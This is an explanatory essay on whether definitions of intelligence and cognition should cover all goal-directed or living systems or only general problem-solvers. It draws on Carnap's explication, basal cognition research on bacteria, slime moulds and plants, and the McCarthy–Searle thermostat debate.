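# Should definitions of intelligence cover every cognitive system or only general problem-solvers?

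## What is the disagreement about?

In everyday use, intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. The word was first used to describe people, and psychologists have tried to measure intelligence with tests since the early twentieth century. Biologists extended the word to other animals, and some now extend it to plants and single cells. Computer scientists named their field "artificial intelligence" in 1955. None of these groups has a definition that the others accept, and much of the disagreement is about how broad the definition should be. Some researchers want it to cover anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, while others want to limit it to systems that can handle many kinds of problems. There is a similar dispute about cognition, which is roughly the set of processes by which a system takes in, stores and uses information to guide what it does.

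Five cases make the options easier to compare:

- A thermostat, which switches the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature.
- A slime mould, an organism with no brain. Some species can find the shortest path through a maze.
- Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.
- A current language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and can translate, write software and solve mathematical problems.
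- An adult human.

An inclusive definition counts every member of some wide class, such as living things or goal-directed systems, as intelligent. A graded definition gives every system a degree of intelligence, which may be close to zero. A restrictive definition counts only systems that can solve, or learn to solve, many kinds of problem as intelligent.

| | Inclusive: all goal-directed systems | Inclusive: all living things | Graded, by range of problems solved | Restrictive |
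|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Close to zero | No |
| Slime mould | Yes | Yes | Low | No |
| Deep Blue | Yes | No | Low, despite its chess | No |
| Language model | Yes | No | Much higher than Deep Blue | Disputed |
| Human | Yes | Yes | High | Yes |

The two inclusive columns differ on three of the five cases, so inclusive definitions do not form a single position. The widest version is somewhat intuitive. *Toward the Axiomatization of Intelligence* (2025) starts from the observation that even simple tools can appear to have something like intelligence. The language model is hard to classify under restrictive definitions because people disagree about how much breadth is enough and whether the system must keep learning. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in machine learning, linguistics, neuroscience and related fields, who agreed most on generalisation,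 adaptability and reasoning as criteria. Only 29% regarded the language systems of the time as intelligent. Those systems have improved a great deal since, so the percentage is a poor guide to what the same researchers would say now.

Published definitions vary widely in which systems they count as intelligent. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 of them from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, which excludes any animal that cannot take one. David Fogel, a computer scientist, included any system that generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", found varying kinds and degrees of intelligence in people, many animals and some machines. Peter Voss, an AI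 developer, required the ability to learn anything.

Another response is to give up the word, as the linguist Emily Bender argued in a November 2026 panel in the magazine Undark. She makes a longer case against the vocabulary in an encyclopedia article, Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, which declines to define the term. She argues that human intelligence is itself ill-defined, with roots in race science and in the idea that one number can represent a person's cognitive abilities. She adds that "artificial intelligence" lumps together protein-structure prediction, chess programs, translation software and much else, which makes separate, purpose-built systems look like one flexible learner. That is a fair complaint about how companies market software, but it is less convincing about a current language model, because a single system can translate, program and answer questions. Someone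 who stops saying "intelligent" also still needs a way to say that a system can take on tasks its designers never prepared it for.

Three terms recur in the literature. Narrow intelligence is good performance on one task or a small fixed set of tasks, such as Deep Blue's performance at chess. General intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, including unfamiliar ones. For example, a person who has never kept bees can read about it, buy a hive and have honey by the next summer. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to any given goal. Skill at planning routes, for instance, is equally useful to an ambulance driver and a bank robber. Instrumental intelligence can be narrow, as in this example, or general.

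"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term became popular because of researchers who disliked how their field was narrowing around 2000, with the chess computer Deep Blue as a prime example.

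### Scope, ranking and inner workings

People who argue about definitions of intelligence often confuse three questions, although answering one doesn't settle the others. The questions are which systems the definition applies to, how it ranks them, and whether it describes what a system does or how it works inside.

Legg and Hutter distilled the definitions they collected into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In this kind of formal work, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, whether or not it has a mind. The environment is whatever responds to those actions with new observations and rewards. The definition therefore applies to a thermostat, but ranks it near the bottom because it succeeds in almost no environments. Readers can correctly call the definition inclusive because of its scope, or say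 that it prizes general problem-solving because of how it ranks agents.

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate more of them. A system has this ability for a given concept if no judge in a chosen set can tell its output from the originals beyond a tolerance ε. The definition is broad enough to include a species that reproduces itself, but it compares systems one concept at a time. A machine that translates better than a person is more intelligent at translation, and Deep Blue was highly intelligent at chess. General intelligence is just competence across a wider range of concepts. Only output matters, so a language model with frozen parameters counts as intelligent even though it can learn nothing new, and so does a system that works largely from memory.

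Other definitions also consider a system's internal states. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang describes any system by three sequences: the percepts *P* it receives, the internal states *S* it passes through and the actions *A* it takes. Someone who wants a machine to resemble a human can require a match in all three, which amounts to simulating the brain, or only in *P* and *A*. Much of the disagreement over language models is about *S*. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* grants that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing research problems, but holds that a system can appear to understand language without understanding it as humans do. More medals would not settle that disagreement, because the two sides already agree about how the systems behave.

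### How a definition can be better without being true

Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct, though they think some are more precise, concise and general than others. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap explained what such a comparison involves in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where he described explication, the replacement of a vague everyday concept with a more exact one chosen for its usefulness. Because the everyday concept has no sharp boundary, no replacement can match it exactly. We can ask only whether a replacement is satisfactory and whether another would be more so.

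The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* entry gives the example of Pluto, which lost its status as a planet in 2006 when the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a nearly round body that orbits the Sun and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Astronomers had adopted a concept that sorted newly discovered bodies more clearly and kept most of the old usage, rather than discovering that they had been wrong about Pluto.

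Carnap set four criteria for a good explication:

- Similarity to the everyday concept. The new concept should work in most cases where people used the old one, although Carnap allowed considerable differences. A definition of intelligence as sprinting speed would be exact and simple, and would fail here.
- Exactness. The rules for using the concept should be explicit. Wang points out that definitions in terms of "mind" or "thinking" do badly on this count, because those words are just as vague.
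- Fruitfulness. The concept should support many general statements, such as scientific laws.
- Simplicity, which matters only when the candidates are about equal on the other three.

His best-known example is "fish". The everyday concept once covered anything that lived in water, whales included. As Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, recounts, zoologists replaced it with a narrower one, which Carnap called "Piscis": cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. Members of that class have far more in common than water-dwelling animals do, so more general statements hold of them, and Carnap thought this worth the loss of similarity. (Biologists now exclude whales mainly because of their ancestry.)

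Breadth alone is not a reason to reject a definition of intelligence. Temperature applies to every object, and Carnap used it as a model of scientific progress: people first sorted things into hot and cold, then compared them as warmer or colder, and finally measured them in degrees. Graded definitions of intelligence are meant to allow the same progression. A broad concept is flawed if its members share too little to support any laws, and whether thermostats, slime moulds and people share enough is partly an empirical question. Measurement does not always help either. Justus notes that Carnap doubted that every psychological concept has an adequate numerical version.

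Carnap's treatment of probability suggests that part of the dispute may have no single right answer. Rival schools had spent years attacking each other's definitions of "probability", and Carnap concluded that they were defining two different things. One was the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, as when a detective says that the butler is probably guilty. The other was relative frequency in the long run, as with a coin that lands heads half the time. Each deserved its own explication. Similarly, a biologist who asks what bacteria and people have in common may need a different definition of intelligence from a safety researcher who asks which machines could cope with unfamiliar tasks. Carnap's method lets several explications of one concept coexist for different purposes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap.

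The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise only because ordinary language is imprecise, and go away once it is made exact. His reply seems good enough for someone who announces a new concept and sticks to it. Strawson's worry is more serious when an argument switches concepts halfway, for instance by showing that a chess program is intelligent in a wide sense and then drawing a conclusion that holds only for general problem-solvers.

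### Chen's comparison of six definitions

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) applies Carnap's criteria to six candidate definitions, looking for one that allows fair comparisons between humans and AI systems.

| Definition of intelligence | Main strength, according to Chen | Main fault, according to Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Score on IQ tests | Measurable, with a long record of use on people | Leaves out infants and animals; developers can train a program for the test |
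| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how researchers already test AI | "Complex" has no exact meaning |
| Maximising reward | Simple | Overvalues greedy agents; human and machine rewards are hard to compare |
| Adapting to environments | Simple, and popular among experts | Too wide, since bacteria and viruses adapt |
| Learning efficiency | Looks at how a system learns, not how much data it had | Ranks children above adults; assumes unlimited data |
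| Predicting accurately | Simple and easy to check | Weather-forecasting systems would count |

Chen prefers to define intelligence as prediction but thinks that definition is incomplete. If two people both foresee rain but only one takes an umbrella, a purely predictive definition rates them equally. Chen therefore redefines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Prediction can be spontaneous or reactive. Spontaneous prediction simulates outcomes without an outside trigger and revises them as evidence arrives, as in planning a trip. Reactive prediction is quick pattern-matching, as in dodging a truck. The ability to benefit, which Chen calls gainability, consists of thinking up possible actions and evaluating the states they lead to.

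To test a laundry robot against a person, for example, Chen would put both in the same simulated world, ask each when to hang the clothes out and bring them in, and check how wet the clothes were at the end. This "universal" definition is fairly restrictive in practice. Chen expects fungi and plants to lack spontaneous prediction, and thinks today's commercial AI agents also fall short because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability.

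Deep Blue listed the legal moves, looked ahead to the positions they led to and gave each position a value, which is very close to Chen's own description of gainability. Chen even cites chess programs to explain how valuing a state works, yet denies that current single-purpose systems are intelligent. One could answer that Deep Blue gained nothing by winning. But that answer depends mostly on what counts as a benefit, and it raises the same problem that Chen found in reward maximisation, which is that nobody knows how to compare what is good for a person with what is good for a machine.

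The verdict on AI agents is also doubtful. Chen describes AI as producing outputs from inputs without updating its expectations. That description fits an image classifier but not an agent built on a current language model, which can write a program, run it, read the error message and change its plan.

Chen also rejects some candidate definitions on weak grounds. Chen argues against reward maximisation using the marshmallow experiment, in which children who waited received more sweets. On Chen's account, a greedy child looks best at each moment, though patience is the more intelligent choice. But researchers who train systems by reward normally count the total over time, and the patient child has the higher total. Chen replies that a good total might be luck, but repeated trials would largely rule that out.

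Chen rejects adaptation as a definition because it would include bacteria, which most people would not call intelligent. This argument relies on similarity to ordinary usage, the criterion Carnap relaxed when he accepted a concept of fish that excludes whales. A biologist who favors an inclusive definition could accept that bacteria are intelligent and argue that the wider concept is more fruitful. Wang uses the same four criteria but defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. He does not want the widest possible concept either, because one that covered everything would be trivial and most people do not consider a program that sorts numbers intelligent. Wang says researchers using these criteria still disagree because the final choice is a weighted sum of scores on the four criteria, and each researcher sets the weights subjectively.

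## Why count bacteria and plants as cognitive?

The biological case for an inclusive definition starts from evolution. Organisms without brains came first and faced the same basic problems as animals: finding food, avoiding harm and reproducing in changing surroundings. If perception, memory and learning in animals grew out of simpler processes in microbes, then researchers who want to understand these abilities in animals should study microbes too. This approach is called basal cognition, a name that dates from a 2018 workshop in Austria. Pamela Lyon and colleagues set out the research programme in *Reframing cognition* (2021).

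*Basal cognition* (Lyon and Cheng, 2023) describes basal cognition as "a method, not a kind of cognition". Biologists often use this method: they work out the principles of a process in the simplest organism that shows it, then test them on more complex organisms. *The cognitive cell* (Lyon, 2015) gives respiration as a precedent. Biologists don't decide whether a microbe respires by how closely it resembles a person, and by following the evidence they found a chemical process that all life shares. Lyon complains that cognition may be the only biological function that scientists still judge so heavily against the human case.

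Lyon and Cheng endorse a definition that Lyon published in 2020, in which cognition consists of the information-processing mechanisms an organism uses to get to know its surroundings, value what it finds there and deal with it productively, so as to survive, grow and reproduce. This covers every living thing, but the reference to an organism's needs excludes nonliving things such as a thermostat, which has no needs of its own to meet. Lyon and Cheng also endorse a shorter definition by the psychologist Sara Shettleworth, which mentions only acquiring, storing and using information and so would include a machine.

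### Six capacities in one bacterium

*Reframing cognition* divides cognition into capacities that researchers can study more or less separately: perception, memory, valence, learning, decision making and communication. Valence is the value a stimulus has for an organism, which may be attracted, repelled or indifferent. How broadly one reads these words matters a lot, and Lyon compares a broad biological meaning of each with a narrow human one.

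| Capacity | Broad biological meaning | Narrow human meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Recognising features that matter for survival | Sensing by means of concepts |
| Memory | Keeping information for any length of time | Keeping information detached from the immediate stimulus |
| Valence | Attraction, repulsion or indifference | The same, plus a judgement that something is good or bad |
| Learning | Any change in behaviour due to experience | Conditioning, or changing the rules that govern one's behaviour |
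| Decision making | Selecting behaviour when many uncertain factors matter | Rational choice and abstract thought |
| Communication | Any mechanism for starting a purposive interaction | Language |

Broad definitions of cognition include even the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each cell has more than 10,000 chemical receptors. It swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new direction. When the concentration of a sugar is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so it drifts towards the sugar. To do this, it must compare the current concentration with the concentration a moment ago, which requires memory. One chemical process inside the cell reacts quickly to a change while another adjusts slowly, and the lag between them serves as the memory. According to Lyon, the memory lasts from seconds to more than five minutes, depending on the receptor protein. Sugar is attractive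 to the cell in the sense that it biases the motors towards longer runs, and the cell has no separate structure for assigning valence.

As an example of learning, Lyon describes an experiment in which researchers kept *E. coli* short of phosphate, a nutrient they need, for 45 minutes, gave them plenty for an hour, and then made it scarce again. These cells began to produce a scavenging enzyme sooner than cells that had not had the first shortage, probably because the first shortage made them build more of the proteins that detect low phosphate, and the extra proteins were still there when the second began. That is learning in the broad sense, but the extra proteins are comparable to a spare torch bought after a power cut. The torch would help its owner respond faster to the next power cut, but we wouldn't say it was what the owner had learned.

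The evidence on decision making is more mixed. Lyon defines it as combining signals from several sources, which *E. coli* does when attractants and repellents are both present. *Cell consciousness*, a 2024 critique of the claim that all cells are conscious, argues, however, that most sensory pathways in bacteria work independently, with no common decision process, though it grants that some bacterial behaviour resembles animal cognition. Lyon's evidence for communication comes mainly from species other than *E. coli*. Many bacteria release signalling molecules and change their behaviour once the concentration passes a threshold, which usually happens when they have many neighbours. This could be communication, or each cell could be using the molecules for its own benefit, to measure how quickly substances drift away from it. Lyon reports that the only explicit tests of the social interpretation,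 in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, supported it.

Lyon adds anticipation to the list. When *E. coli* enters a mammal's mouth, it first gets warmer and only later, in the gut, runs out of oxygen. When researchers warmed cells from 25°C to 37°C, the cells shut down their machinery for using oxygen while oxygen was still available. Similarly, the sugar lactose switches on genes for digesting maltose, the sugar that normally comes next in the gut. After 500 generations in a laboratory where maltose never followed lactose, the cells had lost this response. However, this shows learning by the lineage rather than by any individual cell, because natural selection created the link between the two events and then removed it.

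### Levin's problem spaces and light cones

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist who co-edited the 2021 collection on basal cognition, uses the word "intelligence" itself and defines it as skill in reaching goals within a problem space. A problem space is a set of possible states and the moves between them. For a mouse looking for cheese, it might be a kitchen floor, and for the cells of an embryo, it is the range of shapes a body could take, which Levin calls morphospace. An early human embryo that splits in two usually grows into two whole babies, so the cells can reach the normal shape from an abnormal start. Lyon and Cheng report that Levin sees a "deep symmetry" between navigating morphospace and navigating physical space.

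Levin's second idea, the "cognitive light cone", is the size of the goals a system can pursue, measured in space and time. A bacterium's cone might cover the sugar nearby and the next few minutes. Levin writes in *Bioelectric networks* that people can pursue planet-scale goals that may be achieved long after they die. He thinks evolution enlarged the cone partly through electrical signalling, which lets many cells act as a unit. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis Ciure and Levin, 2025) accordingly treats a body as many agents of different sizes that cooperate and compete.

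Levin's two ideas are defined without reference to neurons or life. Together they amount to a graded definition, under which a thermostat has a little skill in a very simple space and a cognitive light cone about the size of a room. A system can also score high on one measure and low on the other. Deep Blue had superb skill in the space of chess positions but no goals beyond the current game. Neither measure covers the range of problems a system can solve.

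The hard part of this account is deciding what counts as a goal. Rivers reach the sea from many starting points and flow around obstacles, yet few people would credit them with skill. One could say that a system has a goal whenever treating it as having one improves our predictions, an idea close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. By that test, the embryo probably has a stronger claim to a goal than the river, because we can predict the river's course just as well from gravity and the slope of the land.

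### Slime moulds in mazes

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that spends much of its life as a single cell with millions of nuclei, and can spread over 900 square centimetres. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) reviews the evidence on its behaviour. In the best-known experiment, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let the organism fill a maze that had food at two points. It gradually withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until a single tube connected the food sources by the shortest path.

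The mechanism is fairly well understood. Food makes nearby parts of the cell pulse faster, which pushes fluid along the tubes. Tubes that carry more fluid thicken and those that carry less decay, so the shortest connection remains. The earlier maze had only four solutions. In a later one with more than 32,000 possible paths, *Physarum* often settled on a route that was longer than necessary. When the experimenters then changed the maze, it frequently withdrew and started again, after which it always built networks of minimal length.

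Reid points out that none of these maze studies tests learning, since nobody gave the same individual the same maze twice. The better evidence for learning comes from habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus. Researchers made slime moulds cross a bridge laced with quinine, a bitter repellent, to reach food. Their initial reluctance gradually faded over five days. Those accustomed to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, so tiredness or a general loss of sensitivity cannot explain the result. Experiments with salt have been less consistent. One team concluded that the cells absorb the salt, which then acts as the memory. A year later, another team found that repeated exposure to salt made slime moulds more likely to avoid it.

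Slime moulds can also anticipate regular events. When researchers exposed them to cold, dry air at regular intervals, such as hourly, the moulds slowed down each time. After three exposures, they slowed down when the next one was due, even though no cold air came. Unlike the anticipation in *E. coli*, this response depends on what happened to the individual.

### Can pea plants learn?

Plant cognition has had a poor reputation since the 1970s bestseller *The Secret Life of Plants*, which credited plants with mindreading and a preference for Beethoven, according to *Plant cognition after Darwin*. The most important recent experiment is much more careful. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) tested whether peas could learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound meant food.

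Experimenters grew 45 pea seedlings in the dark, each at the base of a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew into one arm and then a blue light came on. The light was always in the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and in the opposite arm for the others. The experimenters kept switching the arms, so only the fan predicted where the light would be. On the fourth day, when the seedlings were about to grow into one arm or the other, 26 of them got the fan without the light, and the other 19 got neither. The fan was placed so that it predicted light in the arm that had not been lit last.

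All 19 seedlings that didn't get the fan grew towards the place where they had last had light. Of the 26 that got the fan, 17 grew where it predicted light (62% in one group and 69% in the other). In a second experiment with 83 seedlings, the effect appeared only when the seedlings were trained during their daytime.

The first result looks strong only because the untreated seedlings all grew into the last-lit arm. If the fan had simply disturbed the other seedlings and made them grow at random, 17 or more would have grown into the "correct" arm in about one experiment in twelve.

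Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and an independent scorer who did not know which treatment each plant had received. Of the 320 plants in the main comparison, 203 grew at the right speed to be counted. Among these, plants exposed to the fan did not differ significantly from plants that were not (p = 0.34 when the fan and light had been in the same arm, p = 0.39 when they had been in different arms). Markel's untreated plants also behaved far less consistently than those in the original experiment, with only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light.

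In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, the original team (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2020) argued that a plant cannot learn that a fan predicts light unless light reliably affects its growth. They suspected that Markel's crowded growth cabinet had let in stray light. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, accepted that irregular growth had made learning harder to detect, but doubted that stray light was the cause. Other studies of growth towards light expose plants for three to 24 hours, so it is surprising that one hour of light, after earlier light from the other side, ever steers every plant. Markel had also used a different variety of pea because the original was unavailable.

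Markel's experiment was therefore a poor test of whether peas can learn, but it is a fairly good reason to distrust the original result, which depends on the perfectly regular behavior of the untreated plants. Earlier research also gives little support for learning in plants. *Debunking a myth*, a 2020 critique of claims about plant consciousness, cites a review of older plant conditioning studies, mostly from the 1960s, which found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results.

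A newer experiment raises the possibility that plants can count. Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, repeatedly gave *Mimosa* plants two days with light followed by one without. Over about 15 days, the plants came to move more in the dark hours before an expected light period and less before an expected dark day. When the researchers shortened the days from 24 hours to 20, the pattern carried over immediately, which suggests that the plants were tracking the number of light periods and not just the hours. With days of random length, the pattern was noisier and appeared only for lengths between 12 and 24 hours. Vishton and Bartosh ask for a replication with more controls, which seems wise given the pea experiment.

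### Are the responses hardwired?

The philosopher Fred Adams thinks scientists who call plants and bacteria cognitive are using the word figuratively or have changed its meaning. He accepts that information guides what these organisms do, but he thinks they respond to their immediate circumstances in a hardwired, inflexible way, much as a garage door stops closing when its sensor detects something underneath.

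Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, reply with evidence that plants respond to more than their present surroundings, and to combinations of conditions. The leaves of *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, turn overnight to face the coming sunrise, and keep doing so for several days without sun. Pea plants with their roots split between a pot with steady nutrients and a pot with variable nutrients grew more roots in the steady pot when it held enough for the plant to live on, and more in the variable pot when it did not. *Potentilla reptans*, a creeping plant, grew upwards when its simulated neighbours were short enough to overtop, spread sideways when they were tall but sparse, and produced broader leaves when they were tall and dense.

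This refutes "here and now" and the garage door comparison. But I think "hardwired" still holds, at least in part, because a fixed rule can take several inputs and include a clock. A programmer could write one that matched the *Potentilla* results in a few lines. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo concede that plants may combine cues by simple rules, with high salt merely overriding gravity. An individual that learned a connection its ancestors had never encountered would be better evidence against hardwiring. That is why the pea results got so much attention, and why the failure to replicate them matters.

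### The demand for representations

Adams's second objection applies however impressive the behaviour is. He thinks real anticipation involves representing the future, and he doubts that plants represent anything. Lee, in *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?*, calls this kind of argument the Representation Demarcation Challenge. It rests on the view that cognition is computation over internal states that stand for things without anyone having to interpret them. A person's memory of salt, for example, stands for salt without any convention, unlike the word "salt" on a jar, which means salt only because people use it that way.

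One reason for the challenge is that representational theories have been successful in explaining human thought. Another is that they keep cognition separate from the behaviour it is meant to explain. If sophisticated behaviour simply is cognition, then saying that an organism behaves cleverly because it is cognitive explains nothing.

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo answer that Adams assumes what he needs to prove. Whether plants anticipate is a separate question from whether representations explain the anticipation. Some theories of human cognition don't use representations at all. Enactivism, for example, treats cognition as the continuing interaction with its environment by which an organism maintains itself. A defender of plant cognition who relies on such a theory must first win a much older argument about whether human cognition needs representations, and enactivists themselves disagree about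 plants.

Lee grants, for the sake of argument, that plants lack the right kind of representation, and proposes setting aside the dispute over whether they are cognitive. Researchers can instead ask which features typical of cognition plants have, such as habituation or electrical signalling, and how closely each resembles its animal counterpart. For example, a Venus flytrap stores an electrical charge for up to 20 seconds after something touches one of its trigger hairs, and closes if a second touch comes within that time. Researchers can study this as a simple memory without deciding whether the plant "really" cognises. Lee compares the question to whether viruses are alive, since settling that would leave most of the interesting biology undone.

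A weakness of Lee's approach is that it takes its list of cognitive features from humans and other animals without explaining why those features belong together. Lee accepts that the approach is not a theory of what cognition is.

### Does a concept that covers all life explain anything?

If everything alive is cognitive, calling an organism cognitive doesn't distinguish it from other organisms. Facchin notes a related drawback in *Why can't we say what cognition is*: the more inclusive the science of cognition is, the more minimal its general principles tend to be.

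The obvious reply is that respiration is also found throughout life, and biologists still learned a lot by studying it as one subject. But that worked because respiration has a shared mechanism, so defenders of basal cognition need to show something comparable, and they have some candidates. Reid reports that slime moulds choosing between a long and a short route respond to the ratio of the lengths, not the absolute difference, which is also how humans, birds and insects compare many quantities. Adding a third, inferior option changes a slime mould's preference between two others, a kind of irrationality that researchers had previously explained by brain mechanisms. Carnap wanted fruitful concepts to produce general statements like these. However, these findings come from one unusual organism, and they might hold for any system that compares noisy signals, including machines, in which case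 the useful category would be wider than life.

Rosciglione (2026) takes a middle position in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, counting only some cases of self-maintenance as cognitive. To qualify, an organism must integrate several signals according to context, select flexibly among responses, use information beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjust as a whole in a way that no simple stimulus-response description captures. Rosciglione thinks research supports attributing cognition to plants in this minimal sense, without consciousness. These conditions make the concept of cognition more informative, but the argument that Adams started could continue over what counts as "flexible" or "simple."

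### Do researchers need a definition at all?

Adams is looking for what philosophers call the mark of the cognitive, a set of conditions that all cognitive things meet and nothing else does. Its advocates hope it will settle whether microbiology belongs to cognitive science and which research traditions deserve support.

Facchin argues that nobody can at present supply a mark that separates cognitive systems from all others. Some proposals rest on intuition. For example, some philosophers insist that cognition must involve representations, despite the success of research that does without them. Capturing our intuitions would not tell scientists what to study. Other proposals try to identify a scientific category, as chemists did with strontium. But cognitive science has competing traditions, which treat cognition as the manipulation of symbols, the activity of neural networks, self-organising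 dynamics or prediction. Each implies its own mark, all are making progress, and there is no neutral way to choose between them. Facchin allows that this could change.

The philosopher Colin Allen goes further. According to Facchin's summary, he thinks cognitive science can succeed without a mark to guide it. The experiments above mostly support his view, since researchers did not need to define cognition to discover that slime moulds get used to quinine. A definition is harder to do without when an argument's conclusion depends on which systems are cognitive. Even then, Facchin's objection applies only to a single mark for every purpose, which Carnap's method does not require.

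Lee more modestly suggests that calling plants cognitive may be most valuable for directing research towards particular abilities and their causes. The label then works much like a hypothesis. If plants are like animals in this respect, they should habituate, form associations and perhaps count, and researchers can test whether they do. By that standard the label has been useful, since it led to the pea and *Mimosa* experiments, but it should also lose some support when a prediction fails.

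### Cognitive but not intelligent?

Writers on basal cognition disagree about whether being cognitive makes an organism intelligent. Nakagaki's team wrote that their maze result showed "a primitive intelligence" in cellular material. The botanist Anthony Trewavas attributes intelligence to plants, and Levin's definition applies the word to groups of cells. Lyon's definition covers only cognition, and *The cognitive cell* treats "intelligence" as another word with no settled meaning. Rosciglione accepts minimal cognition in plants but denies them intelligence in the strong sense, which involves conscious, representational or deliberative problem-solving.

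It seems best to distinguish "cognitive" from "intelligent." Under Lyon's definition, an organism is cognitive if it uses information to stay alive. Under a restrictive definition, its intelligence depends on how many kinds of problem it can solve or learn to solve. *E. coli* is easily cognitive by Lyon's definition, but it can solve very few kinds of problem. *Physarum* can solve more, since it finds routes, balances its diet and keeps time, but nearly all of this is foraging. The *Mimosa* result would be more surprising if it holds up, because no plant's ancestors lived through a cycle of two light days and one dark day.

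## Can there be a mind without intelligence, or intelligence without a mind?

Lyon's definition of cognition excludes the thermostat because it has no needs of its own. Some computer scientists and philosophers would include it. They have argued about the thermostat since the 1970s, largely because it is so simple that everyone can see what including it would commit them to.

### The thermostat's three beliefs

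McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that it is sometimes correct to say that a machine believes something. He considered ascribing a belief to a machine legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too warm, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on. The thermostat doesn't understand the concept "too cold", since those words belong to our language.

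McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. But the description is a little useful. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and the same three beliefs fit them all. When the upstairs of his own house got too hot, McCarthy could ask whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither did; the downstairs controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but failed because a valve was stuck.

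McCarthy also says that the beliefs we ascribe to a machine should be fairly consistent, change sensibly as new information comes in, and explain the machine's behaviour as a way of reaching its goals. Ascribing fewer beliefs is better, so we should ascribe none to a stone. He finds it hard to ascribe beliefs to a car, which is complex, so complexity is not the criterion.

Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that if thermostats have beliefs, AI cannot be a science of the mind, because such a science should explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers. He adds that the difference must lie in the systems themselves. Otherwise an observer could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. In his view, when we say that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature, we are speaking metaphorically about a tool that serves our purposes.

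Searle says openly that he is asserting, not arguing, that thermostats have no beliefs, but he does argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagines himself in a room, matching Chinese symbols to one another by following rules written in English. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks. Some critics replied that the whole system understands, even if the man in it does not. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand. He regards the brain as a machine that thinks, and believes an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers.

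McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, argued that the process run in the head of the man in Searle's Chinese room might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. He compared the two to Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, who share a body. He also rejected Searle's suggestion that his view gives beliefs to telephones and light switches. He compared including thermostats among things with beliefs to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody needs a number system to count no objects or one, but the system works better with 0 and 1 in it.

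That is a good defence of letting a concept cover trivial cases, and it applies equally to graded definitions of intelligence. But it doesn't fully answer Searle, because a description can be useful without being true in the sense in which it is true of people.

McCarthy's criteria apply more usefully to Deep Blue than to the thermostat. One would ascribe to Deep Blue beliefs about the position on the board. These beliefs change with every move and, together with the goal of winning, explain what it does next. Searle would say that IBM's engineers, not the computer, wanted to beat Kasparov, because he thinks any beliefs or desires a computer seems to have are only in the minds of its programmers and users. He would therefore accept that a machine can play superb chess without a mind.

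### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, had already used a chess computer to set out a different view. An opponent could try to predict the computer's next move in three ways. The physical stance means tracing the electrical signals through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. The design stance means working through the program, but the best chess computers of the time were too complicated for that, even for their designers. The intentional stance is more practical. The opponent works out the best move and expects the computer to make it, on the assumption that it wants to win and knows the position.

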